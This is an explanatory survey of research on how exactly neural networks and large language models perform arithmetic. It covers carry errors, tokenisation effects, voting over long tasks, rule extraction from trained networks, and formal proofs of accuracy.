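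To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a unit in the last hidden layer would exceed 3. The calculation took about as much compute as running 5,695 random inputs through the network. With that many inputs, ordinary sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The estimate from the weights was within 30% of the true value, on average, for probabilities a hundred times smaller. It was more accurate than all the alternatives they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

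This advantage depends on the weights being random. In a wide random network, the influences on each unit largely average out, so a few summary numbers describe the activations well. Training creates structure that these summaries can miss, and Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for untrained networks. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version was less accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation.

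Researchers have made some progress on small trained networks. Gabriel Wu's thesis estimates the accuracy of a small recurrent network on an algorithmic task from its weights. Adjusting the weights to raise this estimate often improved accuracy more than further training on cross-entropy did. ARC also roughly matched the efficiency of sampling on its 32-weight network. But in January 2026 it had no method that did so for the 432-weight network, and it posed the problem as an open challenge.

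## How exact is arithmetic in large language models?

A large language model learns to add from the same training that teaches it to write, unlike the small adder that Quirke and colleagues studied, which learned only arithmetic. The model may answer a sum immediately, write out its working first or run a program, and its errors depend heavily on which method it uses.

The most detailed evidence on immediate answers comes from *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. Each model added 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, for a total of 10,000 sums. The prompt asked "What is A + B?" and told the model to write only the answer, much as Sato's prompts did when measuring GPT-5.2's zero-error horizons. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before they reply,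 so this instruction doesn't guarantee that they produced the sum without intermediate steps.

All six models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The marking was lenient, since a reply counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 do far better when they can write out their working.

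In most wrong answers, the model either lines up the two numbers incorrectly or mishandles a carry in a column whose total is close to 10. These two mistakes account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 55.6% of Gemma 3 27B's, the lowest share. Some of the remaining errors were runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and sometimes thousands of digits long.

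### Numbers out of line

The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If a model shifts the first number one place to the left, it adds 5,555,550 and 123,456 and gets 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would match only about 0.002% of the time. Misalignment caused most of the errors made by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

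The size of the shift seems to depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, so 1,234,567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The place value of the first group depends on how many digits follow it. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models read one digit per token and typically shifted a number by one place.

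Long tokens can't fully explain misalignment errors, because models with single-digit tokens made more of them overall. Still, the pattern in GPT-5's accuracy shows a weakness that a tester could easily overlook, because the rules of addition give no reason to expect 60-digit sums to be easier than 59-digit ones.

### Columns that total 9 or 10

Bie and colleagues use "close carry" for a column total of 9 or 10, including any incoming carry, because changing the total by 1 could change whether the column carries. A close-carry error means carrying from a 9 or failing to carry from a 10. For example, an answer to 10 + 19 that begins with 3 instead of 2 contains this error, and so does an answer to 11 + 19 that begins with 2 instead of 3. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close-carry errors.

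Close carries are common. Two random digits sum to 9 with probability 0.1, and to 8 or 10 with probability 0.09 each. A carry comes in about half the time, so the chance of a total of 9 or 10 is about

½(0.1 + 0.09) + ½(0.09 + 0.1) = 0.19

A 75-digit sum therefore has about 15 close carries. Suppose a model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. The probability that a sum with n close carries is entirely right is then

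(1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per close carry, a sum with 15 close carries would be right about 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵). Getting 99% of these sums right would require an error rate of about 0.07% per close carry. At the 1% rate, a 1,000-digit sum with 190 close carries would be right only about 15% of the time.

To test the formula, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and left out those that a model got wrong for other reasons. They set p to match each model's error rate, then counted how many close carries the model handled correctly before its first mistake. If the errors are independent, the probability of handling exactly i correctly before the first mistake should be p(1 − p)ⁱ. The formula fitted Gemma 3 27B well. It fitted several other models less well because they made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, near the right-hand end of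 the sum.

Under this formula, the difficulty of a long carry cascade depends only on how many close carries it contains. A carry that passes through ten columns produces ten totals of exactly 10, and a model with p = 1% would get all of them right about 90% of the time, while the short-carry adder would always fail. Random sums contain too few long cascades to show which description fits better. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) provides some support for the formula. In that study, accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but among numbers of equal length it did not fall steadily as the longest carry grew.

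A language model can also behave like the short-carry adder. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of small Qwen2.5 models. All ten resulting models were right on all 3,000 of their random test sums, which had up to 30 digits. Yet according to the agent's reports, the procedure can fail when five to eight columns in a row, depending on the model, each sum to 9. A random test of that size contains, on average, only about 0.3 sums with a run of five or more such columns.

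### Looking one column ahead

Language models normally write the leftmost digit of a sum first, although that digit may depend on a carry that starts at the far right. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann proposed that models deal with this by looking only one column ahead. They examined Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on sums of three-digit numbers.

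Their heuristic is easy to follow on two examples:

- For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13. They produce a carry whatever the units are, so the first digit of the answer must be 4.
- For 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9. Whether they produce a carry depends on the units, so the heuristic picks 3 or 4 at random.

A sum of two digits can take 19 values, from 0 to 18, and only 9 leaves the carry undecided. Baeumel and colleagues count that case as correct half the time and predict that the first digit will be right 18.5/19 = 97.4% of the time. This treats all 19 values as equally likely, but random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so the prediction should be closer to 95%.

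Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B got 92.2% and 94.0% of first digits right, which is consistent with either figure. Gemma-2-9B got 98.8% right, more than should be possible using only the next column, so it probably also uses some information from the units.

More targeted tests support the heuristic. Baeumel and colleagues tested models on five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different carry pattern, and the models struggled on the two sets in which the tens digits summed to 9. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the answer's digits from a model's hidden activations as it generated the first digit. For Mistral and the Gemma-2 model they probed, the classifiers correctly predicted the units digit less than 24% of the time. Llama-3 writes a three-digit answer as a single token, so it must compute all three digits at once, and the classifiers could predict all of them.

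Adding more numbers makes the heuristic less reliable, because the carry can take more values. With four numbers, the carry ranges from 0 to 3, and a column sum of 28 could mean a carry of 2 or 3. Calculated the same way, the predicted accuracy for the first digit drops to 87.8%.

A model that writes the units digit first doesn't need to look ahead, but it can do much worse if it has rarely practised this order. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that reversing the answer's digits cut accuracy from 81.6% to 22.7% in a version trained on example answers, and from 78.7% to 43.8% in a version trained further on human-style preferences.

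### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a more gradual explanation. They studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers, and concluded that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and then rounds it down. If rⱼ is the sum of the input digits in the column j places to the right, the carry potential is

Φ = Σⱼ rⱼ / 10ʲ

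and the true carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For 45,678 + 54,322 = 100,000, the first digit is 1 because Φ is exactly 1. Replacing 54,322 with 54,321 gives a sum of 99,999 and a Φ of 0.99999. The network has to tell these two values apart before it writes anything.

Wen and colleagues assume that the estimate contains random noise with standard deviation σ. If Φ is a distance d from the nearest whole number, the chance that noise pushes the estimate across it is about Q(d/σ), where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. A value of σ of about 0.05 fitted Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors fairly well (R² = 0.80) and gives these predictions:

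| Distance from a whole number | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | Practically zero |

A close carry always puts Φ within 0.1 of a whole number, which would explain why so many errors occur when Φ is near one. It also suggests that the single probability p in the earlier formula is an average, because close carries followed by a run of 9s would be much harder than the rest.

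Another experiment suggests that the carry is the main weakness. Wen and colleagues decoded the column sum and the carry from the network's last layer and combined them, which gave the correct digit 86.7% of the time. Replacing the decoded column sum with the true one raised this to 90.5%, while replacing the decoded carry with the true one raised it to 96.0%.

The explanation fits multiplication less well. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 products. For two-digit products in Qwen3.5-2B, the noise formula predicted error rates less accurately than a constant would have. When this model got a tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random guesses. The Llama and Gemma models they tested did not show this pattern.

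### Many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J calculate with numbers small enough to fit in one token each. They found neurons (individual hidden values) that respond to simple patterns and raise the scores of matching answers. In 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result, 158, lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond when an input falls in a certain range.

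The model outputs the correct answer because many neurons each raise its score a little, and no single neuron computes it. Nikankin and colleagues call these neurons a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the correct answers. Such a system can be right on nearly every common input, but nothing in it ensures that the neurons' combined contributions give the correct answer the highest score on all of them.

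Claude 3.5 Haiku combines rough and exact calculations. When it adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the answer is near 92, while a parallel path uses the final 6 and 9 to work out that it ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method works if the estimate is off by less than 5, but an estimate of 89 would give 85, which is 10 too low. The model's own explanation is poor evidence of how it calculates, because when asked how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

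Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating those helices. This method resembles the rotations in Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network. The finding may also be compatible with a bag of heuristics, since a model could represent numbers on a helix and still have neurons that use heuristics to select an answer.

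None of these internal studies examined the same models as Bie and colleagues. The similar errors suggest similar causes, but the larger models may well calculate differently.

### Writing out the working

On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested newer models with reasoning turned up high and a limit of 32,768 output tokens. The test had 20 problems at each of 11 sizes: sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. A selection of the results shows how far the models differ:

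| Model | Sums, 10 to 100 digits (60) | Sums, 300 digits (20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (20) | Products (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

The top three models made no mistakes on sums of up to 100 digits, the range in which the 2025 models had struggled. Both the models and the conditions had changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from written reasoning. The results also don't show that the models are exact in this range, because twenty correct answers at 100 digits are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%, and random sums rarely test long carries.

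Errors are harder to deal with when the wrong answer looks like a right one. Most of the open models' errors, and 9 of Gemini 4 Argon's 13, occurred because the model ran out of tokens, which a user can see. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every reply well within the limit, and their seven wrong answers looked like the right ones. These answers differed from the correct sums in 1 to 637 digits. A single wrong digit could come from a missed carry, but hundreds probably come from a skipped digit or a misalignment.

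Written reasoning can make a weak model less accurate. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of Mohsenvand's 220 problems without written reasoning and 3 with it. In all 217 failures with reasoning, the model ran out of tokens.

Supplying the right procedure helps only if the model can follow it reliably. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) compared immediate answers, ordinary written reasoning and a supplied rule that adds one column at a time. On 35-digit sums, Qwen3-32B scored 26% with immediate answers, 14% with written reasoning and 39% with the rule. The rule needs 35 steps at this length, so a model that made independent mistakes in about 2.7% of steps would score 39%. For the other models tested, the rule nearly always did worse than the better of the other two methods.

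### Running code

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. It usually wrote a short Python program to do the addition, and it was the only system whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers grew. It still made some errors, sometimes because it didn't use the tool and sometimes because it copied the program's answer incorrectly.

A model can also give a calculator the wrong calculation. Mohsenvand tested Qwen3.5-0.8B with access to a calculator. After seeing four examples, the model called the calculator in 81% of the cases that needed it, and wrote the correct calculation for 79% of word problems. Special training raised these figures to 99% and 93%.

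### A million steps with voting

Even a small error rate ruins a long calculation if every step has to be right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tackled this problem with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player must move a stack of different-sized discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

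In November 2025, researchers reported a complete run with no wrong moves by GPT-4.1 mini, a model with no built-in reasoning stage. A program called the model separately for every move and gave it a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The program repeated each call until one reply had occurred three more times than any other.

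Suppose each reply is right with probability p and, as the worst case, every wrong reply gives the same wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the probability that the right answer wins is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of around 1 in 1,000 for short replies. At exactly that rate, the formula gives:

| Lead required | Wrong choices per step | Chance of an errorless run |
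|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The run is strong evidence that voting can make a repetitive procedure reliable. It doesn't show that the system is exact on every position, because the shortest solution passes through only about 0.03% of the 3.5 billion legal arrangements of 20 discs. The model also didn't have to find the strategy itself.

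The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. In an early check on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both of two runs. In the full run, if errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such replies reduced these shared errors, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

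Voting cannot correct an error that the model usually repeats. If the model gives the same wrong move in 90% of its replies to a particular position, a single reply is right 10% of the time. With a lead of three votes, the right move wins with probability

0.1³ / (0.1³ + 0.9³) ≈ 0.14%

More votes make this worse, because voting selects the model's most frequent answer. The same would happen in addition if a model that looks only one column ahead always carried when that column didn't determine the carry. Bie and colleagues' formula doesn't rule this out, because it treats errors as independent across the columns of one sum, not across repeated attempts at the same column.

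Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using different models to make repeated errors less likely. Neither is certain to work, because even separately trained networks can fail on the same inputs, as Charton and Narayanan's did.

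## Can a network be trained or proved to be exact?

Testing and voting can make errors rare, but only a proof can rule them out on untested inputs. Since numbers can have any length, a proof for addition has to reduce infinitely many sums to a finite number of cases. This is possible because every column follows the same rule. If a network handles every possible column correctly, and only the carry passes from one column to the next, it adds numbers of any length correctly.

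### Recursive programs

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, used this idea to prove that trained networks could add and sort inputs of any length. They built on the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, in which an LSTM calls small named programs. At each step, the LSTM reads a few symbols from a scratchpad, then calls a program, writes a symbol, moves a pointer or returns to the program that made the call. It learns from traces that list every step.

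In the original traces for addition, one program loops over the columns, and the LSTM's hidden state carries over from each column to the next. Cai and colleagues rewrote the traces so that the program adds one column, moves left and then calls itself. The carry stays on the scratchpad, but every call starts with a blank hidden state, so the network's output can't depend on how many columns it has already added.

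During one call, the network receives only the current column and the next one. Two digits and an incoming carry make 200 combinations, and the next column's two digits multiply this by 100, giving at most 20,000 cases plus those at the ends of the numbers. A tester can run the trained network on sums that cover every case. If it handles them all correctly, induction proves that it adds numbers of any length correctly.

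After training on 200 traces of adding numbers with up to three digits, both the looping and the recursive networks got every test sum right, up to 5,000 digits. However, the finite check works only for the recursive network. In bubble sort, where the training arrays held at most two numbers, the looping network sorted 6.7% of three-number arrays, while the fully recursive one sorted every test array, up to 90 numbers.

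The check runs the trained network itself, so the guarantee already accounts for rounding, as long as later runs use the same arithmetic. But training requires very detailed traces that name each program and mark where every call begins and ends.

### Learning from visible actions

Papazov and colleagues leave those labels out. Their network controls a marker on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, it reads the symbol in the current cell, writes a symbol there, and then moves one cell or stops. It learns from traces of an expert, a hand-written controller that does schoolbook arithmetic on the same grid. Each trace lists what the expert read, what it wrote and how it moved, but not its internal state.

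The trace for 1 + 1 in binary has 26 steps. The expert places a marker under the last digit of the first number, walks right to the last digit of the second number, erases it and walks back along the row below. At the marker, it steps up, adds the erased digit to the one above and passes any carry to the left. It then shifts the marker one place and fetches the next digit, if there is one.

On the walk back, the trace contains the same blank cells and moves whether the erased digit was 0 or 1, so the learner has to discover that the expert is storing a bit, much as in the flip-flop task. With 5,000-digit numbers, that bit has to last for about 5,000 steps.

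The network itself is very simple. Its hidden state h is a list of d numbers, and for each symbol x it has three arrays of weights:

new h = Aₓ h

scores for the symbol to write = Bₓ h

scores for the move = Cₓ h

The network takes the highest-scoring symbol and the highest-scoring move. An exact solution exists if d equals the expert's number of states. In that solution, h has a 1 in the entry for the current state and 0s elsewhere, and multiplying h by Aₓ moves the 1 to the entry for the next state.

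Training only has to come close to such a solution, but the error must be very small because nothing in the update limits the size of h. If h grew by an average of 1 part in 100,000 per step, it would be about e⁵⁰⁰ times as large after 50 million steps, far too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, which can only reach about e⁸⁹.

### Random operands and repeated digits

Papazov and colleagues use two tests of length generalisation. The random test draws ten pairs of numbers of a given length. The stricter test adds every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 777…7 and 222…2. There are 4 such pairs in binary and 100 in decimal. In both tests, the network must match the expert's symbol and move at every step, including the final stop.

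They trained nine networks on each arithmetic task, varying the length of training and the learning-rate schedule:

| Task | Traces | Longest training numbers | Weights | Test limit | Passed the stricter test at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
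| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s takes 50,070,010 steps, and the successful decimal adders got every step right. The testers tried the maximum length first and stopped if the network passed, so a pass doesn't mean they checked every shorter length.

All nine binary adders passed the random test at 5,000 digits, but four failed the stricter test. As with the Neural GPU, the random sums rarely contained long carries. In 111…1 + 111…1, however, the expert adds the second number one digit at a time, so the first 1 it adds causes a carry through the whole first number.

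More conventional recurrent networks also learned from the same kind of traces. One, a gated network, passed the test on random binary sums at 5,000 digits after 500,000 updates. At that point it reached only 526 digits on the stricter test, so anyone who had relied on random sums would have stopped training too early. It needed 900,000 updates to reach 5,000 digits on the stricter test.

### A simulator for other programs

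Papazov and colleagues also trained a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. A universal one carries out the rules in another machine's table, so a single controller can run any program. Here the grid holds the table and the tape, and the controller can place three bookmarks and jump back to them.

A network with 4,335 weights learned this from 75 traces of five programs, on inputs of at most five symbols. It then ran ten programs on 500-symbol inputs without a wrong step, and the longest run took 15.3 million steps. Five of the ten programs were new to it, including ones that reverse or copy a string. All three networks trained for 500,000 updates succeeded on every program, while three similar networks trained for 250,000 updates each failed on one or two.

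### From a network to a table of rules

Long tests can't prove exactness, because no general method can say what length of test would be enough. A direct check of the network's transitions is also hopeless. The smallest network has 11 hidden numbers of 32 bits each, which allows up to 2³⁵² different hidden states. Papazov and colleagues therefore extract a small table of rules from the network:

1. They run the network on sample inputs and record every hidden state.
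2. They link hidden states that lie within a distance ε of each other and treat each linked group as one state of the table.
3. If a group leads to several groups after reading the same symbol, they merge those groups.
4. If one group would require two different actions for the same symbol, they halve ε and start again.

This procedure does not use the expert's internal states. The table for binary addition has 22 states, twice as many as the expert has, so a proof has to show that two different tables always produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

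The proof divides the expert's run into 27 phases, such as "walk back with a stored 1", and pairs each phase with one or more states of the extracted table. For every symbol that can occur in a phase, the two tables must write the same symbol, make the same move and enter states that belong to the same next phase. This takes 50 comparisons. If the grids match before a step, they match after it, and so by induction they match at every later step.

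The argument also has to show that only these situations can arise and that the expert really adds. Suppose the inputs are a and b. After the expert has processed the last k digits of b, the top row holds

a + (b mod 2ᵏ)

Once it has processed all of b's digits, this is a + b.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote eight proofs of this kind, and Papazov and colleagues then checked them. The proofs cover tables for all four arithmetic tasks and the universal machine, on inputs of every length. Programs verified the finite comparisons, and decimal multiplication needs 1,509 of them.

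Even here, a proof for "every input" covers only the inputs in its stated domain. One of the two proofs for the universal machine excludes empty inputs, because the extracted table has no rule for a blank at the first step. None of the network's sample inputs had produced that case.

### Does the proof cover the network itself?

The eight proofs are about the extracted tables. They apply to the networks only under further assumptions, which Papazov and colleagues support with measurements but do not prove.

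When they build a table by grouping hidden states, they assume that no further valid input would add a state or a transition. Their evidence is that the table stops changing as they add sample runs. The table for binary addition stayed the same from the 4th of 100 runs onwards, but the one for decimal multiplication settled only at the 1,870th of 2,000. Even if the last 130 runs had used random inputs, seeing no change would not rule out that about 2% of new inputs would alter the table.

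The order of the arithmetic also matters because it can change the rounding. In the length tests, the program multiplied the arrays in parallel, while the extraction runs went one step at a time, so an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

A second version of the network, whose assumption is easier to state, uses softmax to turn the hidden state and each column of the weight arrays into probabilities. Extra training with a penalty then pushes these probabilities towards 0 and 1, and choosing the largest in each column gives a table. This worked for binary arithmetic and the universal machine, but Papazov and colleagues could not get it to fit even small training sets for decimal arithmetic.

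Let μ be the smallest margin between the right action and any other when the hidden state is perfectly sharp. Suppose the real hidden state never differs from the sharp one by more than a total of ε, and rounding moves each score by at most ρ. The network then always acts like the table if

μ > ε + 2ρ

This is the earlier margin condition with an extra term for imprecise memory. The hard part is to show that ε stays small over runs of any length.

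After the extra training, the largest probability in every column of the two arithmetic networks was within 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of 1. If each step moved 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the probability out of the correct state and none of it returned, half would be gone after about 5.8 million steps, far fewer than the longest additions need. In practice, some may return. Longer training shrank the unwanted probabilities to the smallest positive numbers the format can hold, but not to zero.

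A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can be useless on a real computer, which rounds numbers. Papazov and colleagues construct a softmax network that copies any controller in exact arithmetic, but its margin shrinks at every step. If the margin halved each time, 32-bit rounding would erase it within about 30 steps.

The simplest solution is to discard the network and run the table, which involves no rounding. Papazov and colleagues count the whole process as exact learning because the extraction follows a fixed procedure. The process still benefited from knowledge of the task, at least for decimal multiplication, where they chose 1,645 of the 2,000 sample inputs to cover the steps of the algorithm.

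### Averaging many networks

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, by Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, analyses what training does to a very wide network instead of using extraction. The training examples are local instructions. Binary addition needs four per column, including "if both bits are 1, record a carry" and "move a recorded carry to the next column". Adding 10-bit numbers therefore takes 40 training examples, although there are about a million possible pairs of numbers. The program applies the trained networks repeatedly, up to 20 times for a 10-bit sum, and rounds the result after each step.

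The guarantee relies on several assumptions:

- Each network has two layers, and its hidden layer is infinitely wide.
- The encoding gives every instruction its own direction in the input space, at right angles to all the others, which limits interference between them.
- For any output bit that should be 1, only a few instructions that don't apply to the current input may also set that bit. Addition has at most one, which is within the limit.

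Under these conditions, a network's output for a given bit follows a normal distribution across random starting weights. Its mean μ is positive if the bit should be 1, and zero or negative if it should be 0. A single network can easily land on the wrong side of zero. The average of N networks has a standard deviation of σ/√N instead of σ, so rounding it gives the right bit if N is large enough. With k output bits and a permitted failure probability of δ, it is enough that

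N ≥ 8 (σ²/μ²) ln(2k/δ)

where σ²/μ² takes its largest value over the inputs and output bits.

If this ratio is 10, k is 40 and δ is 1%, one step on one input needs N = 719 networks. Covering all 20 steps on all 4¹⁰ pairs of 10-bit numbers at once multiplies the quantity inside the logarithm by about 21 million, but raises N only to about 2,070. The ratio grows with the length of the numbers, and Back de Luca and colleagues find that N therefore grows as the square of the number of bits.

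They lacked the computing power to train enough networks for addition or multiplication, so their experiment covers only permutations, which rearrange the bits of an input, with up to 30 bits and 50,000 hidden units per network. The number of networks needed for 90% accuracy stayed below the theoretical bound. This supports the theory, but the experiment did not train a network to add exactly. The method also requires new training whenever the numbers get longer, while each of Papazov and colleagues' networks keeps the same weights at every length.

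### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

These methods all shape the training to make a proof possible. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead start with an ordinary trained network and ask how much accuracy they can guarantee from its weights. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

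Gross and colleagues studied networks that find the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Running a network on all 64⁴ (16.8 million) lists gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. They also looked for proofs that need less computation, based on how the networks work. An increase of 1 in a number gives it about 3.4 times as much attention, so most of the attention goes to the largest number, and the network copies what it attends to. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists.

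The first shortcut works because attention takes a weighted average. For the list 5, 63, 20, 40, the related simpler lists contain only the largest number, the last number and one of the others, as in 5, 63, 5, 40. If the network is right on all of these simpler lists, it must be right on the original. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the size of the number range instead of its fourth power.

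Even cheaper proofs treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst about each. Suppose the margin is the sum of two terms, f(x, y) and g(y, z). Then

min (f + g) ≥ min f + min g

The right-hand side is quicker to compute, but f may be lowest at one value of y and g at another, so no input may actually produce a margin that low. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average of g over z into the first term, so that only the remaining variation needs a separate worst case. The average results were:

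| Method | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Separate worst cases, with the averaging step | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Separate worst cases, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first proof takes about 4 million times as much compute as the second. A guarantee of 70.2% means that the network is correct on at least that share of lists. It may also be correct on the rest, but a bound below 100% can't show that the network is exact.

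The main difficulty is small errors that have no known pattern. When Gross and colleagues replaced several weight arrays with simple approximations, each error was small, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would make the problem worse in deeper models.

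A better explanation of how a network works can sometimes lead to a stronger proof of its accuracy. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks trained to combine two elements of a finite group. Modular addition is one such task. The verifier counts a pair of elements as correct only if a lower limit on the margin exceeds an upper limit on the error in the scores. For one network, a proof based on one explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on a rival explanation guaranteed 0%. The first proof shows that the network is exact on that finite domain. The method gave useful bounds for most, but not all, of the trained networks.

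*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for judging explanations of networks, since an accurate and simple explanation should give a tight bound with little computation. A poor bound is harder to interpret, because the network may be inaccurate or the explanation may be wrong or incomplete.

### How much do the traces give away?

A trace contains most of the algorithm. Someone who already knew how to add wrote the expert, and its traces show every digit it fetches and every carry it makes. The 25 traces for binary addition therefore contain much more information than 25 sums with their answers. Papazov and colleagues agree, but reply that people also learn procedures by watching others, and that, by Gold's theorem, inputs and outputs alone are not enough to identify every computable function. The second reply is weak for arithmetic because, as they acknowledge, the theorem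 doesn't prevent a learner from finding one particular algorithm.

The training traces still don't determine the correct rule, because they also fit the incorrect binary adder that stops too early on long numbers. Papazov and colleagues built a similarly faulty controller for multiplication. Their larger softmax networks could represent these faulty rules, yet five of six passed the stricter test at the limit on each task. Something about the design or the training favours rules that work at every length, but the researchers don't know what it is.

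A more serious limitation is that all these proofs need a complete definition of the right answer. Cai and colleagues concede that their check becomes impractical if the digits are handwritten images, because there are too many possible cases. The universal machine can run any program, which widens the range of tasks, but someone still has to write the program correctly. For the uses György and colleagues have in mind, such as applying tax laws written in ordinary language, no one has an expert controller for a network to learn from or be compared with.
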